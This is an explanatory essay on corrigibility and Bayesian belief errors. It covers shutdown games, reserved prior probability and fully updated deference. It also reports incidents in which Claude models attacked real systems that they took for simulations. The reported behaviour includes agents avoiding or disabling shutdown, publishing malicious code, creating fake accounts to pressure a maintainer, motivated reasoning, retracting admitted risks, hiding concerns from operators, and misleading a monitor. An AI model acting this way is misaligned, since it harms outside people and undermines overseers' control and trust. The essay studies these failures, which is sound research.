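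They still decide whether it lets the human reach the button. If the faulty agent can get the reward while avoiding the state where the button works, it does so, and the expected value is negative again. Carey tries repairing the reward. A large reward for shutting down makes the agent shut down even when it isn't faulty, so it produces nothing. Another repair gives the agent exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, for example because the agent can reuse the button's parts.

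Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes, and that the agent should have no incentive to remove it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach. It proves that no single reward can make an agent meet five standard criteria for corrigibility across a broad class of environments, and instead proposes several rewards in a strict order of priority. The agent consults its task reward only after the safety rewards have ruled out forbidden actions. Such an agent could be completely certain of a wrong task reward and still accept shutdown if the safety rewards were right.

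### Repairing the agent with reserved probability

Another way to repair the faulty agent is to change its beliefs by reserving some probability for an error in its formula. The following calculation is not in Carey's paper. It uses the first game, which has no button, and has the faulty agent assign probability epsilon to its formula having the wrong sign. This is a simple case of epsilon-contamination, which replaces a prior P with (1 − epsilon)P + epsilon Q.

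The calculation also depends on how often the human makes mistakes. In Carey's model, the agent assumes that the human usually gives the best order but sometimes picks one at random. If the human picks at random 1 percent of the time, half of those picks are right by luck, so 0.5 percent of orders are wrong.

Suppose the human orders the safe action. The agent has four cases to consider:

| Formula | θ | Prior probability | Chance of the order "safe" | Risky payoff minus safe payoff |
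|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 52θ (the agent's) | 0 | (1 − epsilon)/2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2 + 52θ (the agent's) | 1 | (1 − epsilon)/2 | 0.005 | 53 |
| 2 − 52θ (opposite sign) | 0 | epsilon/2 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2 − 52θ (opposite sign) | 1 | epsilon/2 | 0.995 | −51 |

1. If the agent's formula is right, the order must be a mistake, so its probability is 0.005.
2. If the opposite sign is right, the probability of the order is the average of 0.005 and 0.995, which is 0.5.
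3. The likelihood ratio in favour of the opposite sign is 0.5/0.005 = 100. The odds on the opposite sign therefore rise from epsilon/(1 − epsilon) to 100 times that.
4. If the agent's formula is right, obeying costs it 27 on average, the mean of 1 and 53.
5. If the opposite sign is right, the order makes it almost certain that θ is 1, so obeying saves about 50.7 on average.
6. The agent obeys if 100 × epsilon/(1 − epsilon) × 50.7 is greater than 27. This holds when epsilon is above about 0.53 percent.

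At that threshold, the agent assigns the opposite sign a probability of only about 35 percent after receiving the order. It still thinks the human has probably made a mistake, but it obeys because it would lose more by wrongly disobeying than by wrongly obeying.

With epsilon at 1 percent, the faulty agent follows the human's orders. If the human makes mistakes at the assumed rate, the expected value of the game rises from about −1.17 to 1.37. A sound agent would behave the same with or without this reserve, so adding it would not lower the expected value of this game.

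The same threshold applies if the agent must choose in advance between being bound by the human's order and acting without hearing it. If the agent reserves more than 0.53 percent probability, it prefers to be bound. In this game, reserving enough probability also removes the agent's incentive to avoid the human's control, which hard-coding did not do.

The threshold depends heavily on how reliable the agent thinks the human is. If the agent thinks 1 percent of orders are wrong, instead of 0.5 percent, the likelihood ratio is 50 and epsilon has to exceed about 1.1 percent. If it thinks 10 percent are wrong, epsilon has to exceed about 10.5 percent. Repeating the order helps if the human's mistakes are independent. After two orders to take the safe action, an epsilon of about 0.003 percent is enough. But someone who has misunderstood the situation will probably repeat the mistake, so the agent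 should give the second order much less weight in that case.

This repair also works only if the designers thought of sign errors. Carey notes that a wrong prior over θ, or a wrong rate of discounting future rewards, could cause similar failures. Reserving probability for the opposite sign would not necessarily help with those.

### Checking the reward model against orders

An agent can sometimes notice that its reward model is wrong without having a hypothesis about what the mistake is. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a human's preferences from a series of orders and then does what it thinks the human would like best. If its model is correct, this robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and better when the human makes mistakes.

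Their robot assumes that an action's value depends on certain features, such as its cost or duration, and learns how much the human cares about each one. The robot can make sense of an order only if some set of preferences would make the ordered action the best available. If none would, the robot will never follow the order. Carey's faulty agent is in this position, because no value of θ makes the safe action best.

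Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when the robot has the wrong list of features. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and it still learned to do better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot too many features if its designers are unsure, which is similar to giving it a larger hypothesis class.

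They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would have led it to choose the ordered action. If its model is adequate, its choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the robot obeys all later orders. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own judgement. In the simulations, the test improved the performance of a robot with missing features and did not worsen that of a robot with none missing.

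The test would catch the sign error in a repeated version of Carey's game. When θ is 1, the human keeps ordering the safe action, while the faulty agent's formula always favours the risky one. The agent would fail the test and keep obeying, even if it had given a sign error zero probability. It would also keep obeying when the human's orders were mistaken.

Carey describes an error that the test can't catch. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the agent's software treats the two as a single action. The agent sees the human choose that action every time, as it predicted, and passes the test. But whenever the agent performs the action itself, it carries out the bad version. If the good version was shutting down, the agent will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

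This agent is wrong about the human's choice set, the options the human was choosing between. Such errors also distort what an agent learns about rewards. Suppose an agent sees someone buy vanilla ice cream and assumes chocolate was also on sale. If people pick the flavour they like less 0.5 percent of the time, the purchase favours "prefers vanilla" over "prefers chocolate" by 199 to 1. Three such purchases favour it by almost 8 million to 1. But if the shop never stocks chocolate, the purchases are no evidence of which of the two flavours the person prefers.

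Reserved probability can limit this damage if the agent applies it to the choice set. Suppose the agent gives a 10 percent probability to the shop never stocking chocolate. One purchase of vanilla then favours "prefers vanilla" by about 9.5 to 1, and further purchases can never raise the ratio above 10 to 1.

### Fully updated deference

Even an agent with no mistakes in its model may stop deferring once it has learned enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call this the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an agent thinks that one of several reward functions is correct, and that humans know which. If they try to shut it down, that is evidence that it has been pursuing the wrong one. The agent may then judge it better to shut down and let the humans decide what to do than to continue.

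But the agent has a third option, which is to study the humans until it knows which function is correct and then pursue that function itself. Once it has learned everything it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down before then. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a form of this problem, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

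Ruling out errors in the reward model may be harmless if the correct reward function was among the agent's hypotheses. If it wasn't, the agent will become confident in a wrong one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure what that colour is. The AI has a reason to ask people about colours, but nothing they say about colours will make it doubt that they want paperclips.

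Uncertainty that no observation could resolve doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward will act as if that reward were fixed at the average of the remaining possibilities. And if human behaviour reveals nothing about the correct reward, the agent has no reason to think that humans will pursue it better than the agent would.

A comment by an adviser on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* connects this problem with Carey's. If an agent is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and you ask for chocolate, it may decide that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes and bring you vanilla. If it thinks embarrassed vanilla lovers ask for chocolate as often as real chocolate lovers do, no number of requests will change the relative odds it gives the two explanations. Like the inspection robot with its broken machine and broken gauge, the agent would need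 a different kind of evidence, such as seeing what you buy when you think nobody is watching.

### Whether a capable agent would find the missing hypothesis itself

Some defenders of value learning, the approach in which an agent learns human values from evidence, think that only incompetent agents fail in these ways. To do science, an agent has to accept that the truth may be a theory nobody has thought of yet. Suppose people keep trying to shut such an agent down, even though all its hypotheses together gave this a probability of one in a billion. A good scientist would conclude that a hypothesis was missing and look for new ones. On this view, an agent that can't do this about human values probably can't do it about physics either, and so isn't capable enough to be very dangerous.

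These defenders also argue that unlimited deference is undesirable, because an agent that obeyed every order would obey a criminal or a small child. In their view, an agent that has learned human values better than any single person can state them should treat an order as evidence and weigh it against everything else it knows.

Critics reply that corrigibility is meant for cases where value learning has gone wrong. An agent can reason well and still have a zero in its prior because its designers made a mistake. Carey adds that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which could leave out what matters.

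Much of this disagreement depends on whether the agent treats its reward as a claim about the world. If its goal is "whatever humans value", then its current description of human values is a theory, and the methods it uses in physics could show that the theory is wrong. But if its goal is a fixed formula, better science will only help it maximise that formula. Carey's agent can learn about θ from evidence, but the formula containing θ is a fixed part of its program, so it has no reason to question the sign.

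*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* gives the optimists some support by suggesting that powerful future agents will develop hypotheses partly by planning and reasoning about their own thinking, not only by updating the probabilities of a fixed set of them. But it also expresses scepticism about arguments that infer corrigibility from a proof that an agent will score well on its objective.

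*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that results about whether agents will resist shutdown often leave out the information in the shutdown order. An agent that cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent about evading an order that expresses them. The paper adds that anyone who assumes advanced agents will not care about human preferences has to defend that claim. Carey's game shows that caring may not be enough, because the faulty agent is trying to serve the human but thinks the order is a mistake.

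An agent would also have to keep doubting itself as it learned more. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes this as the property that designers most need to guarantee in advance. It is easy to construct a simple prior that never becomes certain of an abstract claim such as "my reward function is correct", but much harder to build a general reasoner that keeps that doubt while becoming confident about many other things.

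A capable agent may also find the missing hypothesis too late. In Carey's game, the faulty agent gives an order to take the safe action a probability of 1 in 200, so receiving one produces about 7.6 bits of surprise. The optimists expect the agent to look for a new hypothesis at 30 bits, which would take four independent orders. But the agent acts after the first order, and the human loses 50.

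## An agent that is wrong about whether it is being tested

Developers test AI agents in artificial settings before releasing them, and an agent can be wrong about whether it is in a test. An agent that is sure a test is real does little harm and even helps the testers, because it behaves as it would in ordinary use. The opposite error is more dangerous, because an agent that is sure it is in a test may attack a real company that it thinks is a prop. Ordinary evidence also does less to correct this error.

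### Why realistic details are weak evidence

Suppose an agent is working on a long task, and each observation is either a realistic detail or a glitch, such as a placeholder where a name should be. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities for each kind of observation.

| Observation | In a crude test | In a good test | In the real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic detail | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
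| Glitch | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

An agent that assigns only a 1 percent probability to being in a test will soon recover if it is in a crude one. A glitch is 200 times as probable in a crude test as in the real world, so the first glitch raises the odds of being in a test from 1:99 to about 2:1. Recovery takes longer in a good test, because glitches are rarer and each one multiplies the odds by only 10.

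An agent can also be in the real world but 99 percent sure that it is in a test. If it expects a crude test, each realistic detail favours the real world by 0.999/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1, and it needs 21 such details to reach even odds. If it expects a good test, the ratio is about 1.009 to 1 and it needs 508. No single observation in the table can change this agent's mind the way one glitch can change the other agent's. If the test copied reality perfectly, the likelihood ratio would be exactly one, and the agent's probability of being in the real world would never grow. The inspection robot had the same trouble telling a broken machine from a broken gauge.

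Agents are usually unsure how good a test is, and realistic details are mostly evidence about that. Suppose an agent assigns 90 percent probability to being in a crude test, 9 percent to being in a perfect copy of the world and 1 percent to being in the real world. After fifty realistic details, it has all but ruled out the crude test. But those details were just as likely in the perfect copy as in the real world, so the copy remains nine times as probable. The probability that the situation is real rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, and more such details won't raise it further.

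An agent could rule out a test if it saw something that a test could not produce. Websites prove their identity with digital certificates that are extremely hard to forge, so a valid certificate ought to be strong evidence of the real internet, but only if the agent can trust the program checking it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, concluded from a certificate that it had reached the real GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In fact, another AI model was inventing the responses to its commands, including the one that reported a valid certificate. In a similar exercise, Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, considered the possibility that the responses were invented.

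### Models that took the real internet for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve retrieving a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The testers had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

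The models had good reason to start out confident that they were in a simulation, both because of what the testers had told them and because contact with real systems was rare. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. Even an agent that started with a probability that low of being in a real environment would reach even odds after about 15 independent clues that each favoured reality by two to one.

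In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside machines installed it, and then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. It described its surroundings as simulated throughout the nearly 1,900 actions it took. It took the many real internet domains it found as a sign of how elaborate the simulation was, and it treated the security scanners that installed its software as scripted characters in the exercise.

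Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence by showing each output from the run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled only 1 percent that way. It had described 72 percent as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest.

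This gap alone does not prove that the model reasoned badly, because the copies had not been told they were in a simulation and so started from a different prior. An agent that begins at 23,500 to 1 in favour of a simulation should still attribute the first realistic output to the simulation. But its confidence should fall as such outputs accumulate, and Mythos 5 became more confident. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the software, as many as 88 percent of its answers said they might. By about the 250th action the figure was 15 percent, and it was close to zero when the model published the software.

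Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence, which is close to a controlled test of whether the model updates. When signs that the situation was real were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. But the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox, the isolated area meant to contain it, stayed at about 45 percent.

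In a blunter intervention, Anthropic inserted a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. The model then never published the software by its original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A second model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, took the question more seriously. After its practice target shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (roughly 37,500 words) testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It found evidence on both sides, such as genuine security certificates and some implausibly fast replies. It classed 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system and 38 percent as signs of a simulation, whereas a separate copy that saw the same observations one at a time classed 66 percent as signs of a real system. The model decided it was inside a sealed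 replica of the internet and broke into several systems belonging to outsiders.

The model eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. This was partly luck, since in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the name with a fictional one, and it always did when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the company was real.

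Anthropic also reran the task with an added instruction that the research model could end it without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its target was down. Without that option, when the model found clear evidence that one target was real, it just looked for another that might be simulated. An agent that keeps searching like this will eventually find a real system that looks simulated, even if it judges each one fairly well.

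In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the company shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable from the practice network. The model was wrong about what it had permission to attack. Giving more probability to "this is real" would not have helped, because the model already believed that. Adding clues that it lacked permission made it attack much less often.

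### Replays in which the model learned that its target was real

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026 while testing models it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted.

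The model had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", which suggested that it took them for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute wanted to know how much evidence would persuade it otherwise. During a long task, a model writes itself a summary when its full history no longer fits in its working memory. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model carry on, with simulated responses to its commands, or stopped it and asked it about the situation.

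With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay where it continued the task. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it attacked in three of 25 replays.

Other models showed the same split to a lesser degree. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. They left out an eighth model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because it was so often aware of being in a simulation that they could not interpret its behaviour.

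Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the testers. But human programmers who use coding assistants have such files too. The researchers point out that the file fits both explanations equally well, so its likelihood ratio is one and it should not have changed the model's belief.

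Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them the most, even compared with less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Carelessness alone would probably have produced errors in both directions. They call the pattern motivated reasoning and suspect that training for task completion causes it, though they say their evidence for this is indirect.

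### How often models suspect a test

Agents that suspect they are being tested are often right. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented cybersecurity exercises, in which another AI model wrote the response to every command. In 89 percent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that these responses were fabricated. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 percent, and each of the other models did so in fewer than 10 percent.

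A model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. While working, Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time.

Newer models bring up the possibility far more often. AISI returned to the subject in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news story about that report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

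Anthropic has also looked for suspicion that a model doesn't voice, using tools that interpret its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with the 96 percent, because they leave out suspicions that didn't affect what the model did.

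A model that suspects it is being tested can behave better or worse, depending on what kind of test it has in mind. It has less reason to hold back if it thinks its targets are fake, and more if it thinks someone is checking its conduct. In the 100 invented exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent. But Anthropic's newer models were also much more likely to recognise that the exercise was testing their alignment, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from better behaviour and how much from being better at noticing when someone is checking.

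This makes the first error, being sure that one is not in a test, useful to testers. A model that never suspects a test shows them how it normally behaves, but if a model nearly always suspects one, its good behaviour is hard to interpret. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

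Both errors would be harmless if an agent behaved the same way however likely it thought a test was. Anthropic asks for this in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, which cheema quotes. The document allows Claude to say that it suspects a test but advises it to act as if the consequences may be real. The incidents show that Mythos 5 did not reliably follow this advice.

### What behaviour can show about a model's probabilities

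When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents in July 2026, it wrote that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September, the company regretted basing such a strong claim on what Claude said it believed.

An observer who sees an agent attack a target also can't work out how likely the agent thought it was that the target was real without knowing how much the agent cares about the harm. Suppose an agent gains 1 from attacking a simulated target and loses 99 from attacking a real one. It will attack whenever it thinks the probability that the target is real is below 1 percent. If it loses only 1 from attacking a real target, it will attack at any probability below 50 percent, and if it loses nothing, its belief makes no difference.

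The replays of Mythos 5 therefore have more than one explanation. Added signs that the situation was real may have changed what the model wrote without changing whatever probability guided its actions. Or they may have changed that probability, but not enough to outweigh the model's aim of finishing the task. The model seems unlikely to have been completely indifferent to real harm, because the outright statement that the machine was real stopped the original attack. But the model may have treated that statement as a hint about what it was allowed to do rather than as evidence that the machine was real.

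Asking the model for a probability doesn't solve the problem, because the model may lower its estimate when asked to justify its actions. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When asked why it was going ahead in that case, it called the 5 percent a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2 percent, though it had received no new evidence about the target. In other trials where the model conceded some chance of harm and faced the same challenge, it withdrew the concession 56 percent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7 percent of the time.

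Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers, and in 27 percent when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not see. A probability based only on evidence about the target should not change with the audience. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that the model holds back concerns when communicating with people. The model may also have no single underlying probability, and may produce a new one to suit each question.

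Anthropic's interpretability tools gave weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. One of them translates a model's internal activity into sentences, and it described something real for 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated. But such tools sometimes invent content, and Anthropic treats the result as only suggestive.

Comparing a model's judgements can reveal more than examining any one of them. A model that counts an observation as evidence when it is equally probable under both hypotheses has misread the observation, whatever the model's prior or goals. The argument from the coding assistant's file makes this mistake. A model also makes a mistake if it becomes more confident that it is in a simulation both when a website looks fake and when it looks genuine. Before an agent makes an observation, the average of its possible posteriors,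 weighted by how probable it thinks each outcome is, must equal its prior. If one outcome would raise the probability of a simulation, the other must lower it.

The replays are also limited, because they are simulations. A model that says so is correct, and its attack harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues think this doesn't undermine their main findings about Mythos 5, which seldom said its tools were returning made-up results. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated, because models have also said this in real use.

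A model's mistaken belief can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic tried a new monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the event for reckless behaviour. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

### Trapped priors and interpretive blindness

A strong prior can change what an agent takes the evidence to be, which is worse than just outweighing it. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "trapped prior" for a belief that evidence can't correct because of this effect. His main example is a phobia of dogs. Experience combines sensory input with expectation, so if someone expects danger strongly enough, an encounter with a friendly dog feels frightening, and they remember it as another bad experience with dogs. Seeing more friendly dogs then makes the phobia worse.

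The same thing can happen to an agent that is 99 percent sure it is in a test. Suppose it sees four independent clues, each favouring reality by 4:1. If the agent updates exactly, its odds on reality rise from 1:99 to about 2.6:1, so it now thinks its surroundings are probably real. A trapped agent with the same prior and the same clues interprets each clue before updating on it. Because it is nearly sure that it is in a test, it labels each clue "a convincing piece of staging" and then counts that label as evidence for a test. If each label favours a test by 4:1, its odds on a test rise from 99:1 to about 25,000:1.

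One objection is that Bayes' rule does not allow this. The rule uses the prior only once, and the likelihood ratio does not depend on it. A strong prior can make an exact Bayesian slow to change its mind, but it can't turn a clue that the situation is real into a clue that it is a test. The trapped agent uses its prior twice, first to interpret the clue and then to weigh it. On this view, a trapped prior is a failure to follow Bayes' rule, and reserving more probability for "this is real" does not correct that failure. In the example, a trapped agent that started at only 9 to 1 in favour of a test would still become more confident that it was being tested.

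The objection is right about a single clue with fixed likelihoods, but likelihoods depend on background beliefs. Suppose an operator tells an agent that it is not in a test. If the agent thinks operators say this in 10 percent of tests and 1 percent of ordinary use, the message favours a test by 10 to 1. An exact Bayesian with those beliefs becomes more confident that it is in a test when it is told that it isn't. It must also treat silence as slight evidence of ordinary use, since it expects silence in 90 percent of tests and 99 percent of ordinary use. A trapped agent would be unlikely to make that adjustment for silence.

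Nicholas Asher and Julie Hunter study a related failure, which they call interpretive blindness, in agents that learn from what others tell them. Such an agent uses its beliefs to decide which sources to trust and how to interpret them, and the sources it trusts then strengthen those beliefs. Asher and Hunter argue that this can prevent learning even in a hierarchical Bayesian agent, which also assigns probabilities to different ways of interpreting what it hears. The danger is greatest when a body of testimony has an answer to every objection. The hypothesis "This is an elaborate simulation" also has one, because an agent that believes it can attribute any realistic detail to the quality of the simulation.

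An agent that keeps thinking it is in a test may have one of two problems. The evidence may barely distinguish a test from a real system, with likelihood ratios close to one, in which case the agent needs evidence that a test would be unlikely to produce. Or the evidence may be informative and the agent may be misreading it. Mythos 5's behaviour fits the second description better, since copies of the model read most of the outputs as signs of a real system when shown them in isolation.

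That result also suggests a partial remedy. An agent could pass each clue to a separate copy that doesn't know what the agent believes or what it is trying to finish. The copy would estimate how probable the clue is in a test and how probable it is in the real world. The agent could then multiply its own odds by the ratio of these estimates, so that its prior counts only once. Anthropic's copies judged only whether an output looked real or simulated, which mixes the likelihood with the copy's own prior. The agent would also have to allow for clues that share a cause, because a hundred outputs from one well-made simulation are not independent evidence.

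## Epsilon-contamination: reserving prior probability for an alternative

Carey's faulty agent followed orders once just 1 percent of its prior was reserved for a sign error. This is an example of epsilon-contamination, which replaces the original prior P with the mixture (1 − epsilon)P + epsilon Q, where Q is the distribution given the reserved probability. Medical statisticians routinely use such mixtures when they borrow data from old trials, and their experience shows that results depend heavily on the choice of Q.

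Epsilon-contamination began as a model of bad data. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber studied measurements that mostly follow a bell curve, except for a share epsilon that comes from some unknown distribution. A single extreme measurement can shift an average by any amount, so Huber looked for the estimator that performs best under the worst possible contamination. In 1986 James Berger and Mark Berliner applied the same mixture to priors.

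Allowing for contaminated data limits how much one odd reading can change an agent's beliefs, while reserving prior probability for an alternative lets a long run of odd readings change them. Suppose the inspection robot believes that one widget in three is defective, but allows each reading a 1 percent chance of being a false "defective". This allowance makes fifty defective readings in a row only about 2.7 times as probable. Now suppose the robot instead gives a 1 percent prior probability to its gauge being permanently stuck on "defective". If the gauge is stuck, all fifty readings are certain, so after seeing them the robot becomes almost sure that it is stuck.

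### A range of posteriors or a single prior

One way statisticians use contaminated priors is to let Q be any distribution in some set and work out the resulting range of posteriors. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification* (Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas, 2025) describes this kind of perturbation as the classical subject of Bayesian sensitivity analysis.

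Suppose the robot's main prior covers only A (one in three widgets is defective) and B (one in six), and it has seen five defective widgets. On that prior alone, A has a posterior of 76 percent. Now let epsilon be 1 percent and let Q be any distribution over A, B and C, where C says that the machine is broken and 99 in 100 widgets are defective. If Q puts all its probability on C, the posterior of C is 95 percent and that of A falls to 4 percent. If Q puts all its probability on A, the posterior of C is zero. The posterior of C can therefore be anything from 0 to 95 percent, although its prior was at most 1 percent.

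A designer can tell from a range this wide that the conclusion depends on Q, but the robot can't act on the range without a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case. The other approach is to choose one Q and update the mixed prior by Bayes' rule, which gives a single posterior. An agent that has to act will usually need this approach.

### How the reserve component gains weight

Let m_P be the probability that P gave to the evidence, averaged over all the hypotheses in P, and let m_Q be the same for Q. A hypothesis h in the reserve starts with probability epsilon × Q(h). Multiplying this by the likelihood of h and adding up over all the hypotheses in Q gives epsilon × m_Q. The main component's total is (1 − epsilon) × m_P in the same way. The posterior odds on the reserve are therefore

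[epsilon / (1 − epsilon)] × [m_Q / m_P]

Within each component, the hypotheses update as if the other component did not exist. The reserve overtakes the main model once the main model's total log loss exceeds the reserve's by log((1 − epsilon)/epsilon), which is 4.6 nats when epsilon is 1 percent.

In the earlier example, a robot that considered only three defect rates settled permanently on one in three, though the true rate was 60 percent. Suppose the robot's main prior again covers A and B, but the robot reserves 1 percent of its prior probability for a Q that spreads evenly over all defect rates. The table shows what happens if exactly 60 percent of the widgets it tests are defective.

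| Widgets tested | Defective | m_Q / m_P | Weight of the reserve | Forecast that the next is defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 13 | 11% | 32% |
| 25 | 15 | 107 | 52% | 47% |
| 50 | 30 | 3,100 | 97% | 59% |

The reserved alternative, Q, starts to outweigh P at about the 25th widget, and the forecast then approaches 60 percent. This means only that Q predicted better than P. Q would also come to outweigh P if the machine strictly alternated good and defective widgets, but the agent, like Lindley's scientist, would never learn the pattern.

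### What to reserve for

A designer can reserve probability for a specific fault or for a broad family of faults. If epsilon is one in a million and a machine makes only defective widgets, a reserve spread over all defect rates overtakes the main model at the 13th widget, two widgets later than a reserve devoted to C. This short delay is worth accepting because the broad reserve also works at a defect rate of 60 percent, where C never gains on A.

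A reserve that spreads its probability over many outcomes falls further behind the main model when observations are richer. Suppose an agent reads a web page of 1,000 characters, and its main model predicts them with an average log loss of one bit per character. A reserve that treats 100 possible characters as equally likely at each position has a loss of 6.6 bits per character. After one page it is about 5,600 bits behind, even if the main model is badly wrong about what the page means. The hypothesis that "something else is going on" therefore has to make specific predictions before it can overtake the main model. If an agent is sure it is in a test, a useful reserve would be a good model of the real internet.

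Q can also be a mixture of alternatives. An agent could divide its reserve equally among a sign error, a missing feature and eight other mistakes in its reward. Each would start with a tenth of epsilon, so it would need only 2.3 nats more evidence than if it had the whole reserve. Adding alternatives requires little extra data if each makes definite predictions that differ from the main model's.

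### Why a very vague reserve loses

Making Q as vague as possible so that it excludes nothing does not work, and a calculation with two bell curves shows why.

Suppose an agent is estimating an unknown mean. P and Q are both bell curves centred on the same value, with variances σ_P² and σ_Q². The agent observes an average at distance d from that centre, and sampling error gives the average a variance of V. Each component then predicts the observation with a bell curve that combines both sources of spread:

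v_P² = σ_P² + V

v_Q² = σ_Q² + V

At distance d from its centre, a bell curve with variance v² has height exp(−d²/2v²) / (v√2π). Writing R for v_Q/v_P and dividing the height of Q's curve by that of P's gives

m_Q / m_P = (1/R) × exp[(d² / 2v_P²) × (1 − 1/R²)]

The exponential grows as the observation moves further from the centre of P. The factor 1/R shrinks the expression because Q spreads its predictions R times as thinly. Suppose the observation is three of P's standard deviations from the centre. Under P, observations at least that far out occur less than 0.3 percent of the time. If R is 100, the expression is 0.9, so the observation still slightly favours P. If R is 1,000, it favours P by 11 to 1. As R goes to infinity, the expression goes to zero for every observation, and Q never overtakes P.

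Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who also named Cromwell's rule. It also affects online experiments that compare two versions of a product. Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, give a matching formula for comparing "no effect" with a bell curve of possible effects. The comparison is undefined if the prior on the effect is completely flat.

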